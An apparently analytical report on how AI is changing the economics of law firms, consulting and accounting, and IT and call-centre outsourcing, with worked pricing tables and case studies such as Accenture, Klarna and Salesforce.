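The government's fourth example, Lawfairy, is a law firm the SRA authorised in 2025. It charges £149 to assess which UK visa a person can apply for (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*). Its first successful client was a Swiss national whose immigration adviser had prepared an application in the wrong category. Lawfairy identified the right one and referred him the same day to a solicitor, who found further problems and won approval. But generative AI only helps run Lawfairy's interface. The legal conclusions come from rules people wrote into the program, so its authorisation is little evidence that regulators would trust a language model to advise clients by itself.

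Other firms use AI more heavily but keep lawyers in charge. Conclusive Legal opened in November with fixed prices for litigation and document reviews, and describes itself as "human first" (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026). Another new firm, which serves businesses, had more than 150 clients in its first six months (Rose, *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"*, 2026). An AI-based firm that the SRA approved in 2025 has won a case in court (Computer Weekly, *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, 2026). None of these firms has yet shown that it can take much business from established ones.

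Since 2021, Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms, provided that a lawyer in the firm is responsible for compliance. The accounting firm KPMG opened a law firm there in 2025, as did Eudia, a legal AI company. An AI company that owns a law firm can collect the client's whole fee instead of selling another firm a subscription. It also takes on the law firm's liability, and its lawyers still need to meet other states' rules when they work in those states.

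### What happens to the hourly bill

Hourly billing still accounts for 90% of companies' legal spending, according to the *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* from Thomson Reuters, which sells research and AI tools to law firms. Revenue from hourly work is the rate times the hours, so if AI removes a share s of the hours, the rate has to rise by s / (1 − s) to keep revenue the same. A 20% cut in hours requires a 25% increase in the rate, and a 50% cut requires the rate to double.

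Suppose a brief used to take ten hours at $500 an hour, and the firm pays its lawyers $200 for each of those hours. AI costing $100 then cuts the time to five hours:

| | Before AI | Same hourly rate | Double the rate | Fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $5,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $4,200 |
| Lawyers' pay | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| AI | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Left for the firm | $3,000 | $1,400 | $3,900 | $3,100 |

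If the firm charges its old rate, its profit on the brief falls by more than half. With a fixed fee of $4,200, the client saves $800 and the firm makes slightly more profit than before. This assumes that the lawyers spend the other five hours on paid work. If they have no other work but still draw full salaries, the firm makes only $2,100 from the fixed fee, so it needs either more clients or fewer lawyers.

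Law firms can save some time without losing revenue because they already write off part of the work of their associates (the salaried lawyers below partner). Thomson Reuters reports that firms collect 85.6% of the value of associates' work. If AI removed exactly the hours that clients weren't paying for, it could cut associates' time by about 14% before revenue began to fall.

Some firms already pass the savings on to clients. Norton Rose Fulbright told Bloomberg Government that it bills only for hours its lawyers actually work (*AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*, 2026). But in a survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms, 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms had not changed their pricing in response to AI (Law360, *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*). Above the Law calculates that a lawyer who charges $300 an hour and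 loses six to ten billable hours a week would give up $86,000 to $144,000 a year.

Large clients have begun to ask law firms for a share of the savings from AI. Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Goldman Sachs has asked firms how much time AI saves them. Citigroup expects costs per transaction to "come down significantly", and Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its outside legal work up for competitive bids or alternative arrangements such as fixed fees by the end of the year. The banks have reason to be annoyed because associates' average rate at the largest American firms has risen 33% since 2023, to $798 an hour. That increase would keep revenue level if hours fell by 25%, but hours at large firms have gone up.

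Most clients are less demanding. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites a survey in which only 6% of respondents said clients were explicitly pushing for lower costs because of AI. A few of the biggest banks may be acting earlier than other clients. Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, sees no firm-wide shift away from hourly billing yet but expects fixed fees for routine work.

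### A record year for large firms

Wells Fargo surveyed more than 140 law firms, including 69 of the 100 with the highest revenue. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that hours rose 4.8%, and Rubino's *Biglaw Is Riding The AI Boom To A Record First Half* (2026) reports that the rates firms actually achieved rose 7.3%. Together, these increases account for all of the 12.4% growth in revenue, with about three-fifths coming from higher rates. Net income rose 17.5%.

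Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) put demand on pace for its strongest year since 2021, although the company had expected hours to shrink by the middle of the year. AI is part of the reason, because companies need lawyers when they build and finance data centres. This extra work doesn't show that cheaper legal services attract more buyers, and it would fade if investment in AI slowed.

Junior lawyers' share of the work at law firms has risen, whereas it should be falling if AI were replacing them. *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* (Miranda, 2026) reports that associates worked 1.55 hours for every hour worked by an equity partner in the last quarter of 2025. This was the highest ratio on record, above the peak of 2008, when layoffs distorted the figures. The ratio slipped to 1.47 in the first half of 2026, but it is usually lower in that half of the year, and firms were still hiring. Miranda leaves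 open whether AI is making associates more profitable to employ or partners are just doing less of the work themselves.

Spending on lawyers' pay rose 8.3% in the second quarter, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* (2026), while Miranda reports profit growth of 12.9%. So lawyers below the top are benefiting from the boom, but the owners are gaining more. Clients are resisting in small ways. Rubino reports that they are examining invoices more carefully and that firms now wait 8.5 days longer to be paid.

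Clients could also do more of the work themselves. Corporate legal departments took up generative AI sooner than their outside firms, and in a 2024 survey 52% of in-house lawyers expected a larger share of work to move in-house within five years. Thomson Reuters' *The new economics of AI-powered legal services* reports nearly a third of in-house teams are reconsidering firms that can't show value from AI within the next year. These are expectations and intentions, and in the first half of 2026 departments evidently sent out more new work than they took back.

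In 2025, clients moved work to cheaper firms. In the second half of the year, hours grew nearly 5% at midsize firms and less than 2% at the 100 largest. Lawyers' standard rates averaged over $1,000 an hour at the 100 largest firms and about $600 elsewhere. Price therefore matters even to corporate clients, though they were choosing between lawyers rather than deciding whether to replace them with AI.

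Employment has held up as well. Mehta (2026), in *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026*, reports that American legal services employed about 1.237 million people in April, up 20,800, or 1.7%, in a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projections look ahead to 2034:

| | Jobs in 2024 | Projected change to 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 864,800 | +35,900 (4%) |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 376,200 | +600 (0%) |

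The lawyer figures come from O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* and the others from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. In a passage quoted by the careers site New Bearings, the bureau says it expects AI to make paralegals faster at research and preparing documents, which may reduce demand for them. The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026) gives a newer projection that lawyers' jobs will grow 5% by 2035. Such forecasts rely on past trends and would probably miss a sudden change. Paralegals' jobs are probably more at risk than lawyers', because paralegals do much of the work AI does best and no court requires their signature.

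### Who would buy cheaper law

Cheaper legal help could bring in some of the people who now get none. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little help or none for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. They sought help for only about a quarter of those problems. Some couldn't afford it, and others didn't know where to go. Lower prices wouldn't bring in a third group, who didn't think of an eviction or a disputed debt as something a lawyer could fix.

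People also have a limited number of legal problems. Suppose 100 people face a similar dispute, and ten of them hire a lawyer for four hours at $250 an hour, for a total of $10,000. If an AI service handles the whole dispute for $100, all 100 people have to buy it to bring in the same revenue. At $50, revenue falls by half even if everybody buys. People might start paying for help with smaller matters too, such as checking every lease and phone contract, but free chatbots will do some of that work.

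Lawyers would do better if AI brought them clients, as Lawfairy hopes to do. Suppose 60 of the 100 people buy a $100 assessment and a third of those then hire a lawyer for two hours. The lawyers still work 40 hours and earn $10,000, the AI service earns $6,000, and six times as many people get help. If only one in ten buyers goes on to hire a lawyer, the lawyers' hours fall to 12 and total spending to $9,000. Nobody has published figures on how many people go on to hire a lawyer, and Lawfairy is still testing its consumer service.

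Small businesses would probably buy more legal help if it were cheaper. A plumber who is owed $2,000 won't pay a lawyer $3,000 to recover it but might well pay $100. Small businesses also tend to have simple, repeated problems, which makes it easier to set a fixed price. Cheaper claims could also create work for lawyers on the other side, since companies that used to ignore unpaid bills would have to defend more claims in court.

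Lower fees are much less likely to increase demand for large corporate work. If a company pays $20 million in legal fees on a $5 billion acquisition, halving them saves 0.2% of the price, which would rarely affect the decision to buy. Litigation is a partial exception, because each side may spend its savings on more research and motions, which the other side then has to answer. Companies also leave some legal work undone. Nearly 90% of corporate legal department heads told Thomson Reuters that limited resources kept them from doing all that their companies expected. But in-house staff with an AI subscription could do much of this work without adding to law firms' revenue.

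## Consulting and accounting

Management consultants need no licence, so no licensing rule stops a company from asking an AI system for the same advice. Much of their work is research, analysis and slides, which AI now produces in minutes. Yet clients are spending more on consultants each year. Accenture, the largest listed IT consulting firm, raised its revenue by $4.5 billion to $74.2 billion in the year to August 2026, according to Fairfield's *Accenture CEO* (2026). Accounting firms sell much of the same advice, along with bookkeeping, tax work and the audits that the law requires many companies to buy.

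### The staffing pyramid

A traditional consulting firm has a few partners who own the firm and win clients, a layer of managers below them, and many juniors below the managers. The firm charges clients far more for the juniors' time than it pays the juniors, and much of the partners' income comes from the difference. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, PwC and KPMG) are structured the same way.

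A hypothetical project needs 100 hours from a partner billed at $1,000 an hour, 400 from managers at $500 and 2,000 from juniors at $250. The fee is $800,000. The firm pays its managers $200 an hour and its juniors $100, and spends another $200,000 on offices, training, sales and staff between projects. That leaves $320,000 for the partners, although the partner's own time accounts for only $100,000 of the fee. The markup on the juniors' time brings in $300,000.

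Now let AI do 70% of the juniors' hours for $20,000, with managers spending 100 extra hours checking its work. (IBM claims a larger saving. 王 (2026), in *AI替代咨询师，为什么埃森哲收入还在涨？*, describes an IBM project in which six people with AI did what used to take a team of 30.) The result depends on what the client pays:

| | Before AI | Fee unchanged | Client gets the firm's saving | Client pays only for hours worked |
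|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $800,000 | $800,000 | $700,000 | $500,000 |
| Managers' pay | $80,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Juniors' pay | $200,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| AI | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Other costs | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Left for partners | $320,000 | $420,000 | $320,000 | $120,000 |
| Margin | 40% | 53% | 46% | 24% |

AI saves the firm $100,000 in wages. If the firm passes all of that on to the client, the partners earn as much as before. But a client on an hourly contract saves $300,000, because it no longer pays the wages or the markup for the hours AI eliminates. The partners would then need 2.7 such projects to earn what they used to earn from one. Even if they found that many, the juniors would have 1,600 hours of work instead of 2,000.

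The juniors' pay from the project falls by 70% whatever happens to the fee. They also lose some of their training. The newsletter polymathmind describes the pyramid as an apprenticeship, in which juniors learn by gathering evidence and having experienced colleagues challenge their conclusions. Harvard Business Review's *AI Is Changing the Structure of Consulting Firms* (2026) proposes a narrower "obelisk" with three kinds of role: people who build the AI workflows, people who turn the output into recommendations, and people who look after the client. It argues that firms must still train successors for these roles. But each firm has a reason to leave the training to its rivals, since trained juniors can change employer.

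### Clients ask for lower fees

*Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times in August 2026, described companies demanding lower fees or taking work in-house. Bayer is halfway through a six-year overhaul of its SAP business software. It has 30 AI agents helping with coding and testing, and wants far fewer consultants on each installation. Bristol Myers Squibb is ending contracts with outside firms that monitored its systems for cyberattacks, because AI now does much of the monitoring. Its technology chief, Greg Meyers, is pressing other advisers for fixed or performance-related fees. He is happy for them to earn a higher margin if his company also pays less, which is the third case in the table.

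Commerzbank used to pay outside firms to work out which of its old computer systems depended on which others. That could take months, and the bank says AI now does it in days. Spending on outside consultants fell by 24% at UniCredit in the first half of the year and by 9% at Société Générale. Banks cut consulting budgets for many reasons, so AI may explain only part of those falls.

Some clients no longer buy the advice at all. Several executives told the Financial Times that ChatGPT or Claude can write a market research report almost as good as one from McKinsey or Boston Consulting Group. KPMG's head of consulting said in November that clients had stopped paying for some advice because they now got it themselves. They may be getting worse advice without noticing. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports researchers' warnings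 that AI tends to recommend whatever is fashionable in business, though human consultants have a similar reputation and charge more.

Interviews with clients who are cutting back make the cuts look more widespread than they are. The research group Source Global expects worldwide spending on technology consultants to rise by 8% this year, to $420 billion. But only 55% of the Big Four's clients plan to use them more over the next year, down from 80% a year earlier.

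Cheaper advice might also reach new customers. INSEAD Knowledge's *McKinsey in a Box* argues that consultants' prices have left 99% of businesses unable to afford sophisticated analysis. Accenture launched a division in June for companies with revenue between $300 million and $3 billion, and PwC's American head has suggested selling the firm's expertise through a low-cost AI subscription, according to the Financial Times' *Will the IT consulting share price rout ever end?*. At $200 a month, PwC would need about 333 subscribers for a year to match the $800,000 project above. It would also have to persuade them its product was better than an ordinary chatbot.

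### Accenture's shares and its accounts

Sirois (2026) reports in *Accenture Lost 15% Over a Year* that Accenture's share price fell from $285 to less than $117 within a year. By late June, Accenture had lost more than 57% of its market value in twelve months and its French rival Capgemini nearly 40%, according to Holloway's *Consulting Firms Face AI Threat as Shares Slide Up to 57%* (2026). Revenue at the biggest firms kept growing throughout. Accenture's shares were back at about $213 by October 2, 82% above their low, after strong results lifted them 16% in a day. These price swings are a poor measure of how many consultants AI has replaced.

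Accenture's new orders fell by 2% in the quarter to May. Jain and Khandelwal (2026), in *Accenture postQ*, note that attention quickly shifted to those orders and to a narrower growth forecast. But Accenture's *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026) gives several causes that have little to do with AI. The conflict in the Middle East reduced revenue by about $100 million, lower US government spending reduced growth by about a percentage point, and a couple of large contracts were delayed until the following year. Orders rose by 4% in the next quarter.

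Accenture's gross margin was 32.8% in the quarter to May, compared with 32.9% a year earlier, and its operating margin rose slightly to 17%. Margins should have collapsed if clients were paying only for the remaining hours, as in the last column of the table, and should have risen more if Accenture was keeping a large saving for itself. It could have kept the savings on many contracts, because more than 65% of the year's new orders were at fixed prices, according to 王, and a firm on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves until the contract ends. So the savings were probably still modest, or Accenture was sharing them with clients and spending the rest.

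The growth in revenue is also less impressive than it looks. Accenture's consulting revenue rose from $34.1 billion in its 2022 financial year to $36.9 billion in 2026. That 8% increase is probably less than inflation over the four years, and it includes revenue from firms Accenture bought during that time. Nearly four-fifths of the company's growth over the period came from running clients' systems and back offices. Sirois reports that acquisitions also account for most of the 3 to 6% growth Accenture forecasts for its next financial year.

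### Fewer recruits

Accenture's workforce grew from about 779,000 in August 2025 to more than 798,000 in June 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company announced it was letting go of people it couldn't retrain quickly enough, though it still expected total headcount to rise. Fairfield reports that revenue per employee rose in 2026, which the chief executive, Julie Sweet, attributes to AI. Accenture plans to keep hiring in every market in 2027, including at entry level, but more slowly. Some people there may already be losing their jobs because of AI, even though the total workforce has grown.

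Revenue at each of the Big Four grew by roughly 3 to 5% in their 2025 financial years, to about $70 billion at Deloitte, $57 billion at PwC, $53 billion at EY and $40 billion at KPMG. PwC's headcount fell by more than 5,000 that year, to about 364,000. McKinsey shrank from more than 45,000 people at the end of 2023 to about 40,000 in the spring of 2025. KPMG's British firm hired 29% fewer graduates in 2024 than in 2023.

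Given these dates, AI is unlikely to be the main cause. The models of 2024 could help juniors with a slide but could not do most of their work. Consulting firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, when clients rushed to move their business online, and demand then slowed. According to Source Global, American technology consulting grew 7% in 2024 and 3% in 2025, and will likely grow 6% in 2026.

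A pyramid also depends on people leaving, because it has far fewer places for managers than for juniors. A firm of 10,000 that expects 15% of its staff to leave each year will hire 1,500 replacements. If only 10% leave, because other employers aren't hiring, it ends the year with 500 people too many, even though its clients want as much work as before. City AM's *PwC consulting overhaul reveals AI reckoning for the Big Four* links the firms' recent layoffs to this problem.

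AI could play a larger part in the slower hiring of 2026 and 2027. Accenture plans for revenue to grow faster than its workforce and gives AI as the reason. None of the older explanations would predict that plan. But firms like to cite AI to investors because it sounds better than admitting they hired too many people.

### What clients buy besides analysis

A company that hires consultants may already know what it wants to do. Volkswagen recently turned to Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey while it considered cutting up to 100,000 jobs and ending production at four plants. Workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board of a German company that size. A report from an outside firm may carry more weight with them, and with the press, than one from the managers who want the cuts. Even a good report would not have that advantage if the same managers got it from an AI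 system. Hornby and Garfield, who head the consultancy AlixPartners, argue in *AI threatens consultants but they won't go the way of Blockbuster* that trust will decide the industry's future. They have an interest in that being true, but the Volkswagen case supports them.

Clients also hire consultants for temporary labor. A bank that needs 50 more programmers for a year may pay a consultancy rather than hire people it will later have to dismiss. AI competes most directly with this service, because the client wants the work done and cares little who does it.

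Robert Armstrong, a Financial Times columnist, calls getting an organisation to change a "contact sport" that only humans can play (Armstrong (2026), in *Who needs consultants in the age of AI?*). As polymathmind recounts the argument, anything that fits on a slide is becoming a commodity, but executives who want different things still have to agree to a recommendation, and much of what a consultant needs to know about a company is unwritten or political. Analysis used to be most of a consultant's work, and as AI takes it over, consultants are left with persuasion.

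polymathmind replies that the valuable part was always judgement, which consultants exercise from the start, when they decide whether the client has asked the right question and which evidence to believe. An AI answer that is sensible but slightly wrong can travel a long way before anybody challenges it. That is a good reason to keep experienced people on a project. It does not require many of them, and neither does Armstrong's argument. In the invented project, the partner and managers account for only a fifth of the hours.

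The people who persuade an organisation don't have to be consultants. The appliance maker SharkNinja recently spent eight weeks using Palantir's software to analyse its promotions and advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Barrocas, says that technology suppliers working with his own managers did better than outside consultants who didn't know the business. In Source Global's latest client survey, only one in three respondents called a technology project run by outside advisers wholly successful. Even if people still do the implementation, clients may do more of it themselves.

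Audits have stronger protection. Listed companies must have an independent accountant examine their yearly accounts and sign an opinion on them. The company can't do this in-house, and an AI system can't sign the opinion. AI can still do much of the audit work, such as matching invoices to payments, and can check every transaction where people would check a sample.

Companies still need an auditor's signature, but they can push for a lower fee. KPMG told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI and threatened to switch firms if it didn't get a significant fee cut, according to Accounting Today's *AI driving firms, clients to revisit pricing models*. The article also cites a poll in which 35% of accounting firms said clients were questioning their pricing because of AI. Price cuts particularly hurt auditors' revenue because a company needs only one audit a year and won't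 buy more if the price falls. With a price elasticity of demand close to zero, a 20% cut in fees reduces revenue by nearly 20%. Large multinationals have less bargaining power than KPMG did, because most choose among the Big Four and independence rules can exclude a firm that already sells them certain other services.

### What the AI projects earn

Consulting firms hope that helping clients adopt AI will make up for the work they lose to it. Accenture has carried out 18,000 AI projects in four years, according to Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026). Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors in October that efficiencies from AI could affect the business "more than ever before" but that new demand would far exceed the work they replaced.

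The last detailed figures are for Accenture's 2025 financial year, when generative AI brought in $2.7 billion of revenue, according to Whalesbook's *Accenture Bets AI on Growth, Redefining Markets for SMEs*. That was only about 4% of the company's total. Accenture reported $5.9 billion of new orders for generative AI, out of $80.6 billion overall. Sweet now describes AI as part of all the company's work, which may be true but makes its contribution much harder to measure.

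A narrow count also leaves out work that AI projects create. 王 gives the example of a bank that wants an AI agent to answer customers. A demonstration is easy to build, but a working agent needs records held in several old systems. The bank has to connect those systems, decide what the agent may change in an account, log its actions and arrange for people to take over when it fails. Accenture says at least half of its advanced AI projects lead to a data project.

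Much of this work is needed only once. A bank that has put its customer records in order won't pay to do it again next year, although somebody has to keep the agent's information up to date and watch for errors. Clients can also save money by delaying large IT projects, because each new model shortens them, as Jefferies analyst Surinder Thind points out.

Installing software is the bigger worry, since it brings technology consultants $236 billion a year, compared with $140 billion for advice on new technology, including AI. SAP claims that changes to its products will cut clients' spending on outside consultants by up to 50%. Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, laughed at that figure, though he agrees that installation is getting cheaper. If every software company achieved a 50% cut, consultants would lose $118 billion a year, and their advisory work would have to grow by 84% to make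 up for it.

The big consultancies will have competition for the advisory work too. State of AI's *Accenture and Deloitte Are Selling the Same Brain to Every Company* (2026) argues that the largest firms have settled on the same AI models and similar services, which makes it hard for any of them to charge more than the others. OpenAI has started a $4 billion business to install its models at client companies, beginning with the purchase of a consulting firm, Tomoro. Anthropic has formed a similar venture with private equity groups. Both ventures are still tiny beside Accenture and also rely on the big consultancies to reach clients. Kevin McVeigh, an analyst at UBS, says clients are asking for Accenture because it has broader skills. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks the consultancies are endangering their own business by working with the AI companies.

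## IT services and business-process outsourcing

A company that has outsourced its customer support to Manila has already done much of the work of preparing it for AI. It has written down the answers to common questions, connected an outside team to its customer records, and agreed on measures of good service, such as how quickly agents answer and how often they solve a problem on the first attempt. The work is done by phone or on a screen, so it can be done from anywhere. Contracts typically last three to five years, after which the client can move the work without dismissing any of its own staff. Call-centre agents also lack the protection that licences and required signatures give lawyers and auditors.

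Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, reports that AI agents can reset passwords, route requests and do basic troubleshooting with little or no human help. The main obstacle to automating this outsourced work is price, because companies moved it to India and the Philippines for cheaper labor, and AI has to compete with some of the lowest wages in professional services.

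### What a support contact costs

The Philippine outsourcing industry earned about $40 billion in 2025 and employed about 1.9 million people, according to its trade body, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines. That is about $21,000 in revenue per worker, or roughly $11 per hour worked. The two largest call-centre companies have similar revenue per worker. France's Teleperformance had revenue of about €10.3 billion and close to 490,000 employees in 2024. Its American rival Concentrix had revenue of about $9.8 billion and 450,000 employees in its 2025 financial year.

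Suppose a client pays $12 an hour for an agent in Manila, $10 for one in Bengaluru and $30 for one in the United States. Two-thirds of customers have simple problems that take a person nine minutes, and the rest have harder ones that take 18. AI resolves the simple problems and passes the others to an agent, who needs two extra minutes to read what has happened so far. Integration, monitoring and mistakes add 20 cents per contact. Clark, in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, points out that such costs come on top of the charge for the model itself. The average cost of a contact is then:

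| | Manila | Bengaluru | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $2.40 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| AI at $0.20 per solved problem | $1.67 | $1.44 | $3.67 |
| AI at $0.99 | $2.19 | $1.97 | $4.19 |
| AI at $3.00 | $3.53 | $3.31 | $5.53 |

The middle AI price is what Fin charged at launch. At that price, a client with American agents saves 30%, but one with agents in Bengaluru saves only three cents per contact. Escalations account for most of the remaining cost, so a cheaper model helps less than one that solves more hard problems.

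The agents lose the same amount of work whether the client saves two dollars or almost nothing, because human time per contact falls by 44% in every case, from 12 minutes to less than seven. The Bengaluru case at 99 cents is close to the "so-so automation" described earlier, in which workers lose their jobs and hardly anyone gains.

The $3 price comes from Gartner (2026), which expects AI to cost more than that per resolution by 2030, and more than many offshore agents. Its reasons are rising data-centre costs, AI vendors' need to start making a profit, and more complex queries that use more tokens. A password reset seems unlikely to cost $3 when competing vendors can offer it for far less. The forecast is more plausible for hard problems, but those also cost more when people handle them. On the figures above, an 18-minute contact costs $3.60 in Manila.

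### Cutting support staff, and hiring them back

Salesforce's support desk is the best-known case of AI replacing support staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut the desk from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* attributes the figure to that interview. AI and people had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations over the same period. Benioff called it "stunning" that satisfaction scores were about the same for both, according to Briefly's *4,000 Salesforce customer service jobs cut due to AI*.

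Salesforce's own statement, quoted in VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025), was more cautious. The company said it was handling fewer support cases, no longer needed to "actively backfill" support jobs, and had moved hundreds of people to other departments. The reduction of 4,000 support staff therefore includes transfers and unfilled vacancies as well as any dismissals.

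*Salesforce 'Needs Less Heads,' So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (Shein, 2025) reports that Salesforce had cut its support staff by 44%, but that support costs had fallen only 17% since the start of the year. The gap may partly reflect different time periods, but AI also costs money, and the remaining staff probably handle the harder cases. Salesforce sells the AI system it used, so its CEO, Marc Benioff, had a commercial reason to make the results sound good.

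The other famous case is Klarna, a Swedish lender that lets shoppers pay in instalments. Its AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, February 2024, and did the work of 700 full-time agents, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* describes the 700 as contractors and puts the saving at about $40 million a year. That is $57,000 per agent, more than twice the yearly cost of an agent in Manila at $12 an hour, so a company whose agents are all in Manila should expect to save much less per agent.

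Klarna's accounts also suggest that AI explains only part of the fall in its customer service and operations costs, because the larger annual drop, in 2023, came before the assistant existed. These costs were $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to figures Fintech Takes found in the company's share prospectus.

Klarna's service and operations costs then rose to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, from $42 million a year earlier, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna said that quarter that AI was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. It had 32% more active customers than a year earlier, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%. AI may well have helped Klarna grow without hiring many more agents.

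By then Klarna had also started recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted in May 2025 that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). In September he told Reuters that the company had "over indexed" on cutting costs (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025). IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still listed Klarna among the companies bringing workers back more than a year later.

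This was only a partial return to human agents. The assistant was handling two-thirds of all enquiries in May 2025, and its workload grew afterwards. The new recruits were freelancers who logged in from home, an arrangement Siemiatkowski compared to Uber. He hoped they would eventually replace the "few thousand" agents Klarna used through outsourcing firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. If that happened, the outsourcing firms would lose simple enquiries to AI and harder ones to Klarna's own freelancers.

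In February, Gartner (2026) forecast that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. It also cited an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, of whom only 20% had cut agents because of AI. If both figures are right, about one service department in ten would cut staff and later rehire. Gartner didn't specify how many people these companies would rehire, so a company that cut 1,000 agents and later hired 50 "AI supervisors" might count as rehiring.

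Readers often confuse this with Gartner's (2025) earlier forecast that half of the organisations planning large cuts to their service staff would abandon those plans by 2027. In that case, many of the jobs would never have been cut.

Most service leaders in the survey said their headcount was steady even though they were serving more customers. An outsourcing firm that used to win more work whenever its clients grew would lose that growth, even if no client announced a cut.

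### Lower prices in India

India's IT industry has annual revenue of $315 billion, according to the Reuters journalists Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh (2026), in *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts as clients demand more*. Nasscom, the industry's trade body, counts nearly six million employees. The largest firms were barely growing in the quarter to September 2026:

| | TCS | Infosys | Wipro |
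|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue, roughly | $30 billion | $20 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Revenue growth from the previous quarter | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Change in staff during the quarter | +4,258 | +4,480 | large fall |
| Graduates it expects to hire this financial year | 25,000 | 20,000 | 7,500 |

The growth rates come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), and the staff figures from Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026) attributes the slow growth to the conflict in the Middle East as well as to AI.

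Clients are demanding lower prices. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized firm Persistent Systems, told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues that clients want the same work for 25 to 30% less. Dhruvaraj reports that some large companies are reopening contracts before they end, especially for software development, testing and maintenance, though a Gartner analyst says the practice isn't yet widespread.

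Contracts that charge for people or hours are the most exposed, because the client can see when a team shrinks. About 80% of TCS's contracts for finance, personnel and other business services now tie payment to results. Cognizant, an American firm with most of its staff in India, agreed to split the savings from AI with Daimler Truck. HCLTech agreed to work for the German utility E.ON without pay for the first year, and later payments will depend on efficiency gains.

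A vendor that guarantees a low price takes the risk that AI won't improve as planned. Tech Mahindra's chief executive, Mohit Joshi, says some rivals are already pricing in productivity gains of 70 to 80% over five to seven years. Infosys says it has walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense.

Profit margins have held up so far. TCS kept its operating margin at 24% and Infosys at 21% in the September quarter, and Dhruvaraj partly credits AI in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026). The firms therefore seem to be cutting costs about as fast as clients are pushing prices down.

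Employment is harder to interpret. India's five largest IT firms added 16,055 people between April and September, up from 3,097 a year earlier, but the increase looks larger because TCS was laying people off in 2025. Ishwarbharath B and colleagues put those layoffs at more than 12,000, while Business Standard gives nearly 20,000. The lower figure matches the cut TCS announced, and the higher one matches the fall in its total workforce over the following quarter, which also included people who left and whom TCS didn't replace.

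Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that headcount and revenue are still growing at similar rates. This doesn't prove that AI has had little effect, because if three engineers do the work of five and the client pays 40% less, revenue per engineer stays the same.

V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, says coding agents have ended the industry's need for large numbers of junior programmers. Infosys still plans to hire 20,000 graduates this year. In the boom year to March 2022, it hired about 85,000 and TCS hired about 100,000. Most of the decline since then came before AI could do much of a junior programmer's job.

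For now, mid-career workers may be at greater risk. Neeti Sharma of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital says layoffs exceed replacement hiring among those with five to 12 years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. Hiring for AI, cloud, security and specialised engineering jobs is growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall has fallen by 3%. A manual tester with ten years' experience may not qualify for these jobs.

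### The work that AI brings

Like the big consultancies, outsourcing firms reply that AI projects also bring them new work. The brokerage Systematix expects this to sustain demand (webindia123, *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms*, 2026), but thinks pressure on prices could increase in the near to medium term (webindia123, *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services*, 2026).

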